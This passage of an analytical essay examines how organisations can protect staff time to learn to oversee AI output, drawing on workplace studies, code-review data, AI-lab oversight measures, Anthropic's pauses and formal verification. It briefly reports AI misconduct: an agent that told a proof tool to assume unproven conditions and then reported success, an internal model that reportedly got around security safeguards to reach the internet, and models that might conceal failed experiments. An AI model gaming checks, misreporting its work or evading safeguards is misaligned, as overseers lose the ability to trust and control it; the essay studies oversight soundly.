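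If staff really do save 26 minutes a day, that is about 6% of a 37-hour week, which would be enough to reserve 5% of working hours for learning without reducing the office's output. But the office cannot also use that time to cut staff, and a finance ministry may already have planned cuts based on the saving.

Suppose an appeals office has ten referees and buys a tool that is supposed to save 20% of their time. The ministry removes two posts in the next budget. The tool turns out to save only 12%, so the work needs 8.8 referees and the office has eight. Each of them now has 10% more work than hours to do it in, before spending any time learning about the tool. If the ministry had waited for the true figure and removed one post, nine referees would have shared the work of 8.8. Together they would have had only about seven spare hours a week, or nearly 50 minutes each, but that would be enough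 for a monthly half-day of practice with faulty drafts.

Once the posts have gone, the office can easily fall into the capability trap, in which staff meet current targets by giving up the work that would help them meet future ones. Legal duties make the trap harder to escape. A software company whose reviewers fall behind can postpone a feature, but a benefits office has to decide every valid claim, often by a deadline, and claimants cannot go elsewhere. The team in the earlier example left cases unchecked when it reserved 10% of its hours for learning, and a benefits office often has no lawful way to leave cases unchecked.

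Public bodies have one advantage in training their overseers, because people who lose a case often have a legal right to appeal. Each successful appeal may reveal an error that an overseer missed and explain what was wrong. An office could collect these cases for supervised practice, with answers from a court or tribunal instead of the vendor. The collection would be incomplete, because many people never appeal. Staff would learn little from it about errors that favoured the claimant, or about claimants who gave up because the decision looked authoritative.

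## Oversight and staff time in companies and AI laboratories

Companies are freer than public bodies to choose how to use the time AI saves. They can turn work away, hire mid-year, or let staff spend the spare hours learning. If premise 3 is right, other work will still fill those hours unless someone reserves them.

### Where the saved hours go

The closest look at this is *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026), an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 employees. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, the two Berkeley researchers observed staff on site two days a week from April to December 2025. They also held about 40 interviews with people in engineering, product, design and operations. The company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them.

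Staff worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Product managers and designers began writing code, and some people sent prompts to AI tools during lunch. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a passage on workers who wrote code by hand while an AI produced another version, or who ran several agents at once. He had noticed the same effect in his own work and called the productivity boost "exhausting".

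The wider range of tasks gave other people more work to check. Engineers at the company spent more time reviewing and correcting code that colleagues had written with AI, often after an informal request in a chat thread or at someone's desk. If a designer uses AI to build a web page in two hours that would have taken an engineer six, and an engineer then spends 90 minutes correcting it, the company has still saved two and a half hours. But nobody planned for those 90 minutes, so they come out of the engineer's unscheduled time, which could have been used for learning.

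Ranganathan and Ye warn that the early gains can give way to fatigue, weaker decisions and lower-quality work. In their Harvard Business Review article, they recommend that companies adopt norms for using AI, including intentional pauses and more contact between people, but they have not yet tested whether such norms work. A pause to reconsider a decision is closer to checking time than to learning time.

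The study supports premise 3, because the hours saved filled up with work even though no manager ordered it. But it covers only one company, whose staff chose to use AI and may have been unusually keen on it. Observation and interviews also can't separate the effect of AI from that of an unusually busy year. The researchers did not count the AI errors that tired staff missed.

### Surveys of learning and checking time

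Most surveys on this subject come from companies that sell software or advice. Workday, which sells HR and finance software, published *Beyond Productivity* in January 2026, based on a survey it commissioned of 3,200 people who use AI at work. About 85% said that AI saved them one to seven hours a week. Nearly 40% of the saved time went on rework, such as correcting errors, rewriting text and verifying output.

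At that rate, someone who saves five hours a week spends two of them on rework and keeps three. An employer could reserve one of those three hours for learning without losing output. But respondents to Workday's survey more often said their organisations put the savings into technology (39%) than into developing employees (30%). Two-thirds of leaders called skills training a top priority, but only 37% of the employees with the most rework said they had access to it.

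Hours of rework are a poor guide to the quality of oversight, because people correct only the errors they notice. Suppose two offices use the same tool, and it makes 20 errors a week in each. Staff in the first office catch 16 and spend eight hours fixing them, while staff in the second catch four and spend two hours. The second office appears to benefit more from AI, although it releases 16 errors a week, compared with four in the first. Workday also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells its own AI features and blamed much of the rework on generic tools.

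The consultancy BCG, which advises companies on adopting AI, surveyed more than 10,600 workers in 11 countries for *AI at Work 2025*. Only 36% thought their AI training was adequate. Among those with at least five hours of training, 79% used AI regularly, compared with 67% of those with less. BCG presents this as a reason to train people, but people who already use AI a lot may also seek out more training.

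An employer would measure regular use if the purpose of training were to get value from its AI subscriptions. More use may even make oversight harder, because a team that uses AI more has more output to check. Instruction can also backfire, as it did for Dell'Acqua's consultants. An employer could therefore give staff five hours of training and see more of them using AI without knowing whether they catch more of its mistakes.

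### Code that waits for a reviewer

Software companies keep better records of review than most employers because a colleague normally has to approve each pull request. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 47% of developers use AI tools daily and that AI generates half of the new code at Google. People still review much of this code, and they cannot read several times faster than before.

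Chen and Stratton's estimate that coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23% is lower than some vendors' figures. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analysed the records of more than 10,000 developers for *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Where teams used AI heavily, developers merged 98% more pull requests, and the average pull request was 154% larger. Together, these increases would mean about five times as much changed code to review. Review times rose by 91%, and bugs per developer rose by 9%.

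Faros AI sells a product that helps companies find bottlenecks, so it has an interest in showing that they have one. It also compares heavier with lighter use of AI, and the heavy users may have differed in other ways. Chen and Stratton's study is probably a better guide to an ordinary firm. Even the 23% it reports can cause long delays if reviewers were already busy.

A standard formula from queueing theory shows why. If pull requests arrive at random times and take varying amounts of time to review, the average time from submission to approval is:

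average time = 1/(c − s)

Here c is the number of pull requests the team can review in a week, and s is the number that programmers submit. Suppose a team can review 100 a week and receives 80. The average time is 1/20 of a week, or two hours of a 40-hour week. If AI raises submissions by 23%, to 98.4, the team can still just keep up, but programmers wait an average of 1/1.6 of a week, or 25 hours, which is more than twelve times as long.

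By the same formula, reserving time for learning delays reviews more when a team is already busy. If the team that receives 80 pull requests a week reserves 5% of its reviewing hours for learning, it can review 95 a week, and the average time rises from two hours to two hours and 40 minutes, which hardly anyone would notice. If the team receives 94 a week, the same 5% raises the average time from under seven hours to 40 hours. A company would therefore do better to reserve learning time before the coding agents arrive, because doing so will be much harder once its reviewers are overloaded.

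Reviewers can shorten the queue by reading less, but the formula assumes that they take as much care as before. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers for a report published in January 2026. Although 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Of those surveyed, 38% said that reviewing AI code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's. The developers were describing their own habits and may have exaggerated how carefully they check.

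Data on defects point the same way but are less certain. DORA, a research programme run by Google, estimated in 2024 that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability, a measure based on how often software changes cause failures and need fixing. Its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals again linked AI use to less stable software. Both findings are correlations in survey answers, so they don't show how many failures a more careful or better-trained reviewer would have caught.

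DORA has also come closest to measuring the effect of reserved learning time in software. Its researchers estimated from survey data that giving developers dedicated work time to explore AI tools is associated with a 131% increase in a team's AI adoption. This suggests that developers use such time when they get it. But Google, which runs DORA, sells AI coding tools, and the estimate is again about how much people use AI rather than how well they oversee it. No software company appears to have published a comparison of how many faults its reviewers caught before and after it reserved time for them to learn.

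Planted faults would make such a comparison fairly cheap, because software teams already have tools that can block a faulty change from release.

In Shen and Tamkin's study, people who used AI fell furthest behind on debugging, so spending any reserved hours reading more AI-written code may not be enough. Practice at finding the cause of a fault would be closer to the skill that reviewers need. Formal verification, in which software proves that code meets a written specification, may leave less of this work for people.

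### The oversight gap in AI research

The same review problem is more serious in AI laboratories, because the code and experiments they check go into building the next AI system. Chan and colleagues discuss what happens as AI takes over parts of this research, such as proposing ideas, writing experiments and analysing results. They say people oversee the process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-generated work for errors.

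They define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Suppose a laboratory's agents run 1,000 experiments a month, of which 300 are important enough to need careful review. Staff properly review 240 of them, leaving 60 without proper review. A year later, the agents run 3,000 experiments a month, and 900 need careful review. If the laboratory has doubled its oversight to 480 reviews, 420 experiments still lack proper review. Reporting only the doubling would make oversight look much better than it was.

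Oversight capacity is a separate quantity in the framework. It includes people's ability to understand the research, including their expertise, and the staff and monitoring tools available to control it. A laboratory may not use all of its capacity for oversight. The one in the example might have enough skilled people to review 600 experiments but review only 480 because managers have assigned some of those people to a product launch.

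Automation can ease the shortage of staff time for oversight. If AI writes the code and runs the experiments, researchers have more hours for oversight. AI systems also leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and companies can subject AI agents to continuous monitoring that staff would not tolerate. Better AI tools could do some of the checking, and more capable systems might make fewer errors.

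But Chan and colleagues add that researchers may spend the hours they save on making AI more capable, which would increase the need for oversight. Ranganathan and Ye observed the same pattern at an ordinary technology company, where the stakes were lower. Automation could also produce results that people find harder to understand, and lead companies to employ fewer researchers. The remaining researchers might do so little of the work themselves that they lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code they need to identify errors. This is premise 2 applied to AI research, though Chan and colleagues present it as a possibility, not a measured effect.

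Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures for tracking automation and its consequences. They recommend five of these to companies that want to know how automation affects oversight.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Effort, according to Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far people rely on AI where errors cost most | Among the easiest to start with |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether saved hours go to oversight or to more research | Among the easiest to start with |
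| Lists of what AI systems may do | How much agents can do without a person's approval | Among the easiest to start with |
| Incidents of AI subversion | How often AI systems work against the people in charge | Somewhat more |
| Reviews of past oversight | How many defects got past the people checking | The most |

What staff miss is the most important measure for the question of learning time, and also the hardest to collect. A laboratory can find out fairly quickly how many hours its staff spend on oversight, but it has to go back through old work to find out what they missed. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures together. They would regard it as a serious warning if a company relied on AI for more of its important decisions while more defects turned up in AI-generated research.

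Time records would be more useful if they separated checking from learning. A researcher who reports ten hours of oversight a week might have spent all ten approving experiments, or eight approving them and two studying how the latest model tends to fail. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations build time-tracking software for laboratories, and this software could record the two activities separately at little extra cost. They also want governments to develop ways for companies to report some measures confidentially, because details of how a laboratory works can be commercially sensitive.

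### What outsiders have learned about monitoring

Little of this information is public, so the best evidence about oversight inside a laboratory comes from outside reviewers with special access. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has published two reviews of the AI company Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read Anthropic's internal version of the report. They examined the claim that Anthropic's models had a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. They thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker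 than readers of that version would suppose.

This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during the publication review. The findings do not show why the monitoring was weaker. The staff might have lacked time, knowledge or good tools, and each cause would need a different remedy. Still, a laboratory that is safe mainly because its models have limited abilities will need better oversight as those abilities grow.

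The second is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), whose reviewers had extensive private data. They agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In the wider assessment that includes this review, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

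Faster AI progress can make overseers' knowledge go out of date sooner. Suppose staff need four weeks to learn how a new model tends to fail. If the laboratory replaces its main model every 26 weeks, they have that knowledge for 22 of those weeks, or 85% of the time. If it replaces the model every 13 weeks, they have it for nine, or 69%. To get back to 85%, they would have to learn how each model fails in two weeks. Faster progress may instead mean that new models arrive at the same rate but each differs more from the last.

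### Pauses in AI development

The obvious way to give overseers more time is to slow AI development, and many people in the industry want that option. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI might soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. They argued that society may need more time to "strengthen oversight", among other things. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

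Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. He followed it in late November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed laws to slow development and described steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily, including two pauses.

The first is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a model) and the quality of its alignment. No incident prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic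 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei may extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

The second is a waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during the 14 days.

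### Learning time or testing time

Neither pause counts as learning time. Staff have to deliver better security and alignment by January, so the six weeks are project time. They will surely learn something, but they would on any difficult project.

The 14-day wait looks more like testing time. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a similar delay explicitly for that purpose. A developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each saved version of a model. For a fixed number of days afterwards, the developer could use that version internally only for safety testing. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90. The post argues that it should probably grow because more capable models have problems that take longer to surface, such as those that appear only during long tasks or when many copies work together.

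Testers who spend a fortnight giving a new model unusual tasks will know more about its weaknesses than colleagues who first use it in their daily work. Whether that improves oversight depends on who does the testing. A specialist team might report that the model conceals failed experiments, while the researchers who will supervise it every day spend the fortnight on other work. Cohen and Levinthal's doubts about gatekeepers apply here, because those researchers need enough background to recognise a concealed failure when they see one.

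A waiting period also restricts what a company does with a model, but not how many hours its staff work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Researchers therefore still have experiments to run and AI-written code to review.

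Suppose ten people oversee a laboratory's AI research, and the company officially pauses for 14 days. Each person has ten working days, which makes 100 in total. If testing the new model takes 70 of those days and reviewing the old model's output takes 20, ten are left, or one day each to learn. If reviewing takes 40, they are ten days short and have no time to learn.

Moving people may add more to oversight than either pause. Parekh reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff had already moved to alignment, security and safeguards work from teams that make models more capable, and that over 100 more are now moving. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the larger move. If 100 people work full-time on safety for six weeks, they contribute 3,000 working days and can continue after January. They already know how the models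 are built, but some will have to learn how to test a model for deception or judge whether monitoring works. Anthropic will get less from them at first if it expects results before they have had time to learn.

### How much time the pauses buy

The AI Futures Project, an outside research group that forecasts AI progress, modelled both pauses and expects them to have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the group estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although it thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because other research continues during the delay.

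The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the model if Anthropic maintains it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. It would then delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock used the project's model to estimate that the wait would delay a later milestone, superintelligence, by 37 days. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

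Critics consider this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic loses control of its AI. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days, and he thinks the company should stop altogether. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought a false claim of this kind would provoke a whistleblower.

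These estimates concern when capabilities arrive, and oversight could improve more than they suggest if staff use the time well. But if dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, overseers have only two or three more days to prepare. Any larger benefit has to come from changing what people do in the weeks they already had, as the transfers to safety work do. Lifland also sees value in practising the technique, since a company that has already held back one of its own models for 14 days should find it easier to do so for 90.

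A laboratory could test whether its overseers learn anything during a wait. On the first day, they would review a sample of the new model's work that contains planted faults. Half of the overseers, chosen at random, would then spend three of the ten working days trying the model on cases of their own, while the rest spent those days on the standard tests. On the last day, both groups would review a fresh sample. If the first group had improved more, the laboratory would have a reason to reserve three days for such trials in every later wait.

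## What could take the place of staff learning time

Premise 4 is that no other arrangement works as well as learning time. An organisation that can't spare the hours could try to make errors easier to see, leave some cases to the AI alone, have software check the work, limit how much work arrives, or pay specialists to judge it. Each option still requires somebody to know something, but the options differ in how much knowledge is needed and how many people need it.

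### Warnings and confidence marks

A tool that marks its uncertain outputs could show overseers where to look. According to a summary of earlier research in *PaperTrail* (2026), uncertainty cues reduced overreliance on AI in one recent laboratory study, and highlighting the AI's confidence helped people catch errors in another. Sources that people could check also helped, while explanations made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. Some signals slowed people down without reliably helping them tell good answers from bad ones.

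*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment with marks showing where an AI was uncertain in its answers. When single words or parts of words were marked, people agreed with the AI more often but did not get better at detecting its errors. When relations within the answer were marked, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They seem to have treated the marks as a substitute for checking other sources.

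A confidence mark also misses any error the AI is confident about. The team in the earlier example catches 80% of the faults in its 1,200 weekly outputs, or 48 of 60. Suppose a new mark flags 120 outputs that contain 42 of the faults, which would be a very good signal. The team now catches 90% of the faults in the flagged outputs, but only 30% of those in the rest, because staff feel safer about them. In total it catches about 43 faults, down from 48. To avoid this, staff have to know which kinds of error the mark misses.

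The 2026 trial of warning signals for physicians could not test whether such signals can replace training, because it had no group that saw them without having taken an AI course.

### Giving each case to a person or to the AI

Organisations could also stop asking people to check everything. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 227 professional radiologists used AI predictions when reading chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the AI's predictions for some cases and not others. The same was true of the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

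The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although seeing clinical history did. The radiologists took the predictions into account, since their estimates moved towards them. Seeing the predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

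Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors in how people update their beliefs. They describe the updating with a formula based on log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a condition is present:

new log-odds = b × evidence from the AI + d × own log-odds

Someone who combined the information correctly would have b and d both at 1, and would count the AI's evidence only to the extent that it added to what they already knew. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

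Suppose 20% of patients have a certain condition. From an X-ray and a patient's history, a radiologist puts the probability at 25%. The AI's estimate, based on the same faint shadow she saw, is 50%. If that estimate reflects nothing she hasn't already considered, she should stay at 25%. But if she treats it as separate evidence, she will multiply her odds by four, because the starting rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4 and 50% means odds of 1 to 1. Her estimate would rise to 57%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, it would rise to about 35%. Giving the AI too little weight makes the error smaller, but her estimate still rises when it should stay the same.

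Given these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that it is usually best to give a case either to the radiologist or to the AI. If missing a diagnosis is harmful enough, radiologists should handle about 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having a radiologist read every case unaided, the best division reduced serious mistakes and saved about $4.90 of the $10 that a reading costs.

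The same research group tested this kind of division in an online fact-checking experiment. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) first measured how often people judged a statement correctly after seeing the AI's estimate of the chance that it was true. If the AI's estimates are reliable, its verdict will be right 95% of the time on statements it gives a 95% chance of being true. The AI should decide those cases if people who see that estimate are right only 88% of the time. If the estimate is 60% and people who see it are right 70% of the time, people should decide.

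The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and left the other cases to people. Showing people the AI's estimate for those cases added almost nothing. Where a person had to make every decision, a three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact probability. The researchers used the first stage of the experiment to predict the accuracy of five policies, and the second-stage results were within 1.6 percentage points of each prediction.

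The two experiments offer different explanations for why people make poor use of AI. In the radiology study, the explanation is that people give too little weight to the AI, and in the fact-checking study, it is that they are too confident in their own judgement. Either way, people would benefit from learning how accurate they are. The radiologists had read about the AI's performance and seen 50 examples of its output, but they still made both errors. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases should go to radiologists with AI. Better training could therefore reduce the need to divide the cases, although dividing them might also replace training.

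If an organisation divides cases between the AI and its staff, overseers do not need to learn about the cases the AI decides alone, because nobody reviews those individually. Somebody still has to determine when the AI's confidence can be trusted, and again after each update. This requires cases with known answers. In the radiology study, five specialists with at least ten years' experience provided those answers.

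Dividing the work between AI and staff could free some time for learning. If the AI decides half of a team's 1,200 weekly cases and the other half take 30 minutes each instead of 20, the team needs 300 hours a week instead of 400. It could spend some of the 100 hours saved on practice, unless the employer cuts posts. Staff may need more practice than before because the AI takes the easy cases, a problem Bainbridge's operators also had.

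The best division of work between people and AI also changes as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues ran their fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, people should still decide a substantial but much smaller share of statements. By their estimate, this division would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every statement to the AI. Better-trained overseers may soon have little to add in fact-checking of this kind.

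### Machine-checked proofs

In formal verification, software takes over part of the checking. Somebody writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, in a language a computer can process. An AI system then writes a proof that the program meets the specification. Mistakes in the proof do no harm, because a small checking program rejects any invalid proof. Kleppmann (2025) wrote in *Prediction* that he would much rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

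Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Proofs like these used to take experts years. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which check whether a program fails when given large numbers of generated inputs. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

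The proofs cover 239 of these test programs, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a model of one type of chip running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within those limits, they rule out crashes and memory errors more reliably than any human reviewer could. But they don't show that a program gives the right answer, so a billing library that never crashes could still charge every customer twice.

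Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes faults that proofs missed at the German security company secunet. AI agents wrote a collection of security software, and a proof tool confirmed all 49,280 required conditions. But one agent had put two items in the wrong order when calculating the keys for an encrypted connection. The specifications did not mention the order, so the proofs did not cover it. The connection seemed to work until the first encrypted message reached an independent program, which could not read it.

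In another case, an encoding function was wrong for all but the smallest version of an encryption scheme, and standard test data for the larger versions revealed the error. When an agent could not prove some conditions, it told the tool to assume they were true and then reported success, but a human reviewer caught this.

Philipp supervised the work on that encryption scheme for about six hours, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for something comparable. He estimates that supervision took 20 to 40 times less effort than verification by hand, though this rests on a single comparison. The main task left for a person was checking the specification against the published standard, which requires understanding the standard. The junior developer's six weeks of work also gave them practice, so a company that no longer needs that work will have to train its future supervisors some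 other way.

Some work is also hard to specify precisely. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, contrasts a database, whose job has a clear mathematical description, with a user interface, for which there are guidelines and preferences but no formula. A benefits ruling has parts of both kinds. Software can confirm that a cited section exists and that the dates add up, but nobody has a formula for whether a witness was credible.

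### Who judges the specification

An organisation could ask another AI system to check the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, show in *The proof is in the spec* how an AI-written specification can go wrong. Researchers gave an AI system the false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. The system translated the statement into formal language but restricted x to whole numbers of zero or more. No such number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false statement became provable.

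Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications. Using a different agent to judge a specification from the one that wrote it seems to help. *SWE-Proof* (2026) warns that an agent is a poor judge of its own specification because it has already settled on an interpretation of the request. In an audit where other agents attacked such specifications, a third to a half of those written in one setting were rejected, and nearly two-thirds in another.

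In *claimcheck* (2026), one step translates the formal specification back into ordinary language, and a second model compares the result with the original request. The second model did worse when it was also given the formal version, in all four languages tested. The plain-language version could also help human overseers, since a benefits expert who can't read formal code can read a sentence about who qualifies. But *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct, because the intention exists only in the user's head.

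In mathematics, the meaning of a result can stay in dispute when no expert has judged it, even if a machine has checked the proof. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) compares two sets of results that OpenAI published in 2026. In May, one of the company's models disproved a conjecture in geometry. The same day, five mathematicians published a version they had checked and digested, and the result soon entered the literature. In August, OpenAI published ten results with machine-checked proofs. Four weeks later, people were still arguing about whether the formal version of one of them had the intended meaning.

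The statements that a person had to judge made up only 55.6 kilobytes of the August proofs' roughly 20.6 megabytes, or less than 0.3%. The disputed statement was 223 lines long. Kallel and El Louadi call that an afternoon's reading for the right person, but certifying it could take days. It contained 22 definitions of its own, which a reader had to compare with the standard ones. Few people know both that branch of mathematics and the formal language. The project's records listed AI agents as the reviewers.

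Kallel and El Louadi add that people who read a proof line by line also noticed in passing whether the statement made sense. Machine checking removes that reading, so somebody has to check the statement's meaning separately. They recommend a named specification reviewer with allocated time. Their evidence is two cases from one company, and they acknowledge that somebody might have read the statements without recording it.

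Their proposal moves the learning to specialists. If ten referees each practise for half a day a month, an appeals office spends 60 working days a year on practice. Two specialists who each practise for a full day a month would need only 24. The office would save time, but it would depend on two people who can fall ill or resign. Like Cohen and Levinthal's gatekeepers, the specialists would also need colleagues who know enough to work with them, which here means recognising which drafts to refer. The specialists' hours also limit how many drafts they can judge. If they have 60 hours a month between them and each referral takes three hours, they can judge 20 drafts a month, however many the tool produces.

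### Limits on volume

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to restrict the work that reaches its reviewers. Its *Explaining the New Policies* states that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. For 2027, it limited each author to five papers, made submissions public and required a video of an author explaining each paper.

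The cap did not keep the total down. STOC lists 1,665 papers for 2027, or about 17 for each of the committee's 99 members. The committee had thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600, but had also warned that there could be many more without new rules. A limit per author cannot stop more authors from submitting. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, limits newcomers to one paper and other authors to 20.

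The video requirement shifts some of the work of understanding a paper from reviewers to authors. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should last 20 to 30 minutes and reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper because of a poor talk alone. A software company could similarly require programmers to explain an AI-written change before anyone reviews it. The programmers would have to learn what the code does, and reviewers would receive fewer changes that nobody understands. STOC describes its rules as experiments, and it is too early to know whether they improve the reviews.

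An employer has more control over volume than a conference does because it can limit the total. If the team that checks 1,200 outputs a week reduces its intake to 1,080, it can still check every output and frees 40 hours, which could go to more careful checking or to learning. Lower volume therefore works better as a source of learning time than as a substitute for it, since a reviewer who can't recognise a fault will miss it at any speed. A benefits office that has to decide every claim can't reduce the number of claims, but it could use AI for fewer of them.

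### Sampling audits and AI reviewers

Instead of checking every output, an organisation could have an expert audit a random sample. If the auditor examines 60 of the 1,200 outputs, the work takes 20 hours a week instead of 400. The sample will contain about three of the 60 faults. An auditor who recognises 80% of them will catch two or three, and about 57 faulty outputs will go out, compared with 12 under full checking. Audits therefore suit work where errors do little harm or are easy to reverse. They can also show when a tool has got worse.

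They work only if the auditor is skilled, because an audit counts only the faults that the auditor recognises:

measured fault rate = true fault rate × auditor's detection rate

If 5% of the AI's outputs contain errors and the auditor catches 80% of them, the measured error rate is 4%. If the auditor's skill declines until they catch only 40%, the measured rate falls to 2%, and managers may conclude that the tool makes half as many errors as before. Planting known errors in the sample would expose the decline. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare sampling audits with full human review of AI output, so the case for sampling audits rests mostly on arithmetic like this.

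AI reviewers can examine every output at low cost. STOC allows its reviewers to use AI but expects it "to support, not replace, their judgment". For the 2026 conference, STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors feedback from an AI tool before they submitted, partly to catch technical mistakes that would otherwise reach a reviewer.

Suppose an AI reviewer catches 45 of the team's 60 faults and never rejects a sound output. The other 15 faults are among the 1,155 outputs left for staff to check. If staff still caught 80% of them, three would get through instead of 12. If the remaining faults were the subtle ones and staff caught only 40%, nine would still get through. But staff would now meet one fault in every 77 outputs instead of one in 20, so they would have less reason to look hard and fewer chances to learn from real failures. They would probably need practice on planted errors to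 make up for this.

### What each alternative does to learning time

| Arrangement | Effect on the need for learning time | What somebody still has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and proofs of a stated property | Removes it for the faults they cover | Whether the property is the right one |
| AI decides confident cases alone | Removes it for those cases | When the AI's confidence deserves trust |
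| Specialist reviewers | Moves it to fewer people | The subject, the tool and which cases to refer |
| Sampling audits | Moves it to fewer people | How to recognise faults without help |
| Warnings and confidence marks | Reduces it at most | What the marks fail to show |
| Limits on volume | Reduces it at most | The subject and the tool, as before |
| AI reviewers | Reduces it at most | How to find the faults that the AI reviewer misses |

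The arrangements at the top of the table are the strongest evidence against premise 4. A machine check finds memory errors in software, or breaches of the rules in the nurses' rota, better than a trained overseer does, so teaching staff to find those faults by eye would waste their time. The premise is more plausible for legal rulings and other work where nobody can state in advance everything that makes an output correct. Even there, an organisation could have only a few specialists do the learning, provided that it protects their time.

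Organisations can also combine these arrangements. An appeals office might have software check citations, send doubtful drafts to two specialists and audit a sample of the rest. It would still need some learning time, but much less than an office where every referee checks everything. How much less is unknown, because no trial appears to have given one group of overseers learning time and another group one of these arrangements, then compared how many planted errors each let through.
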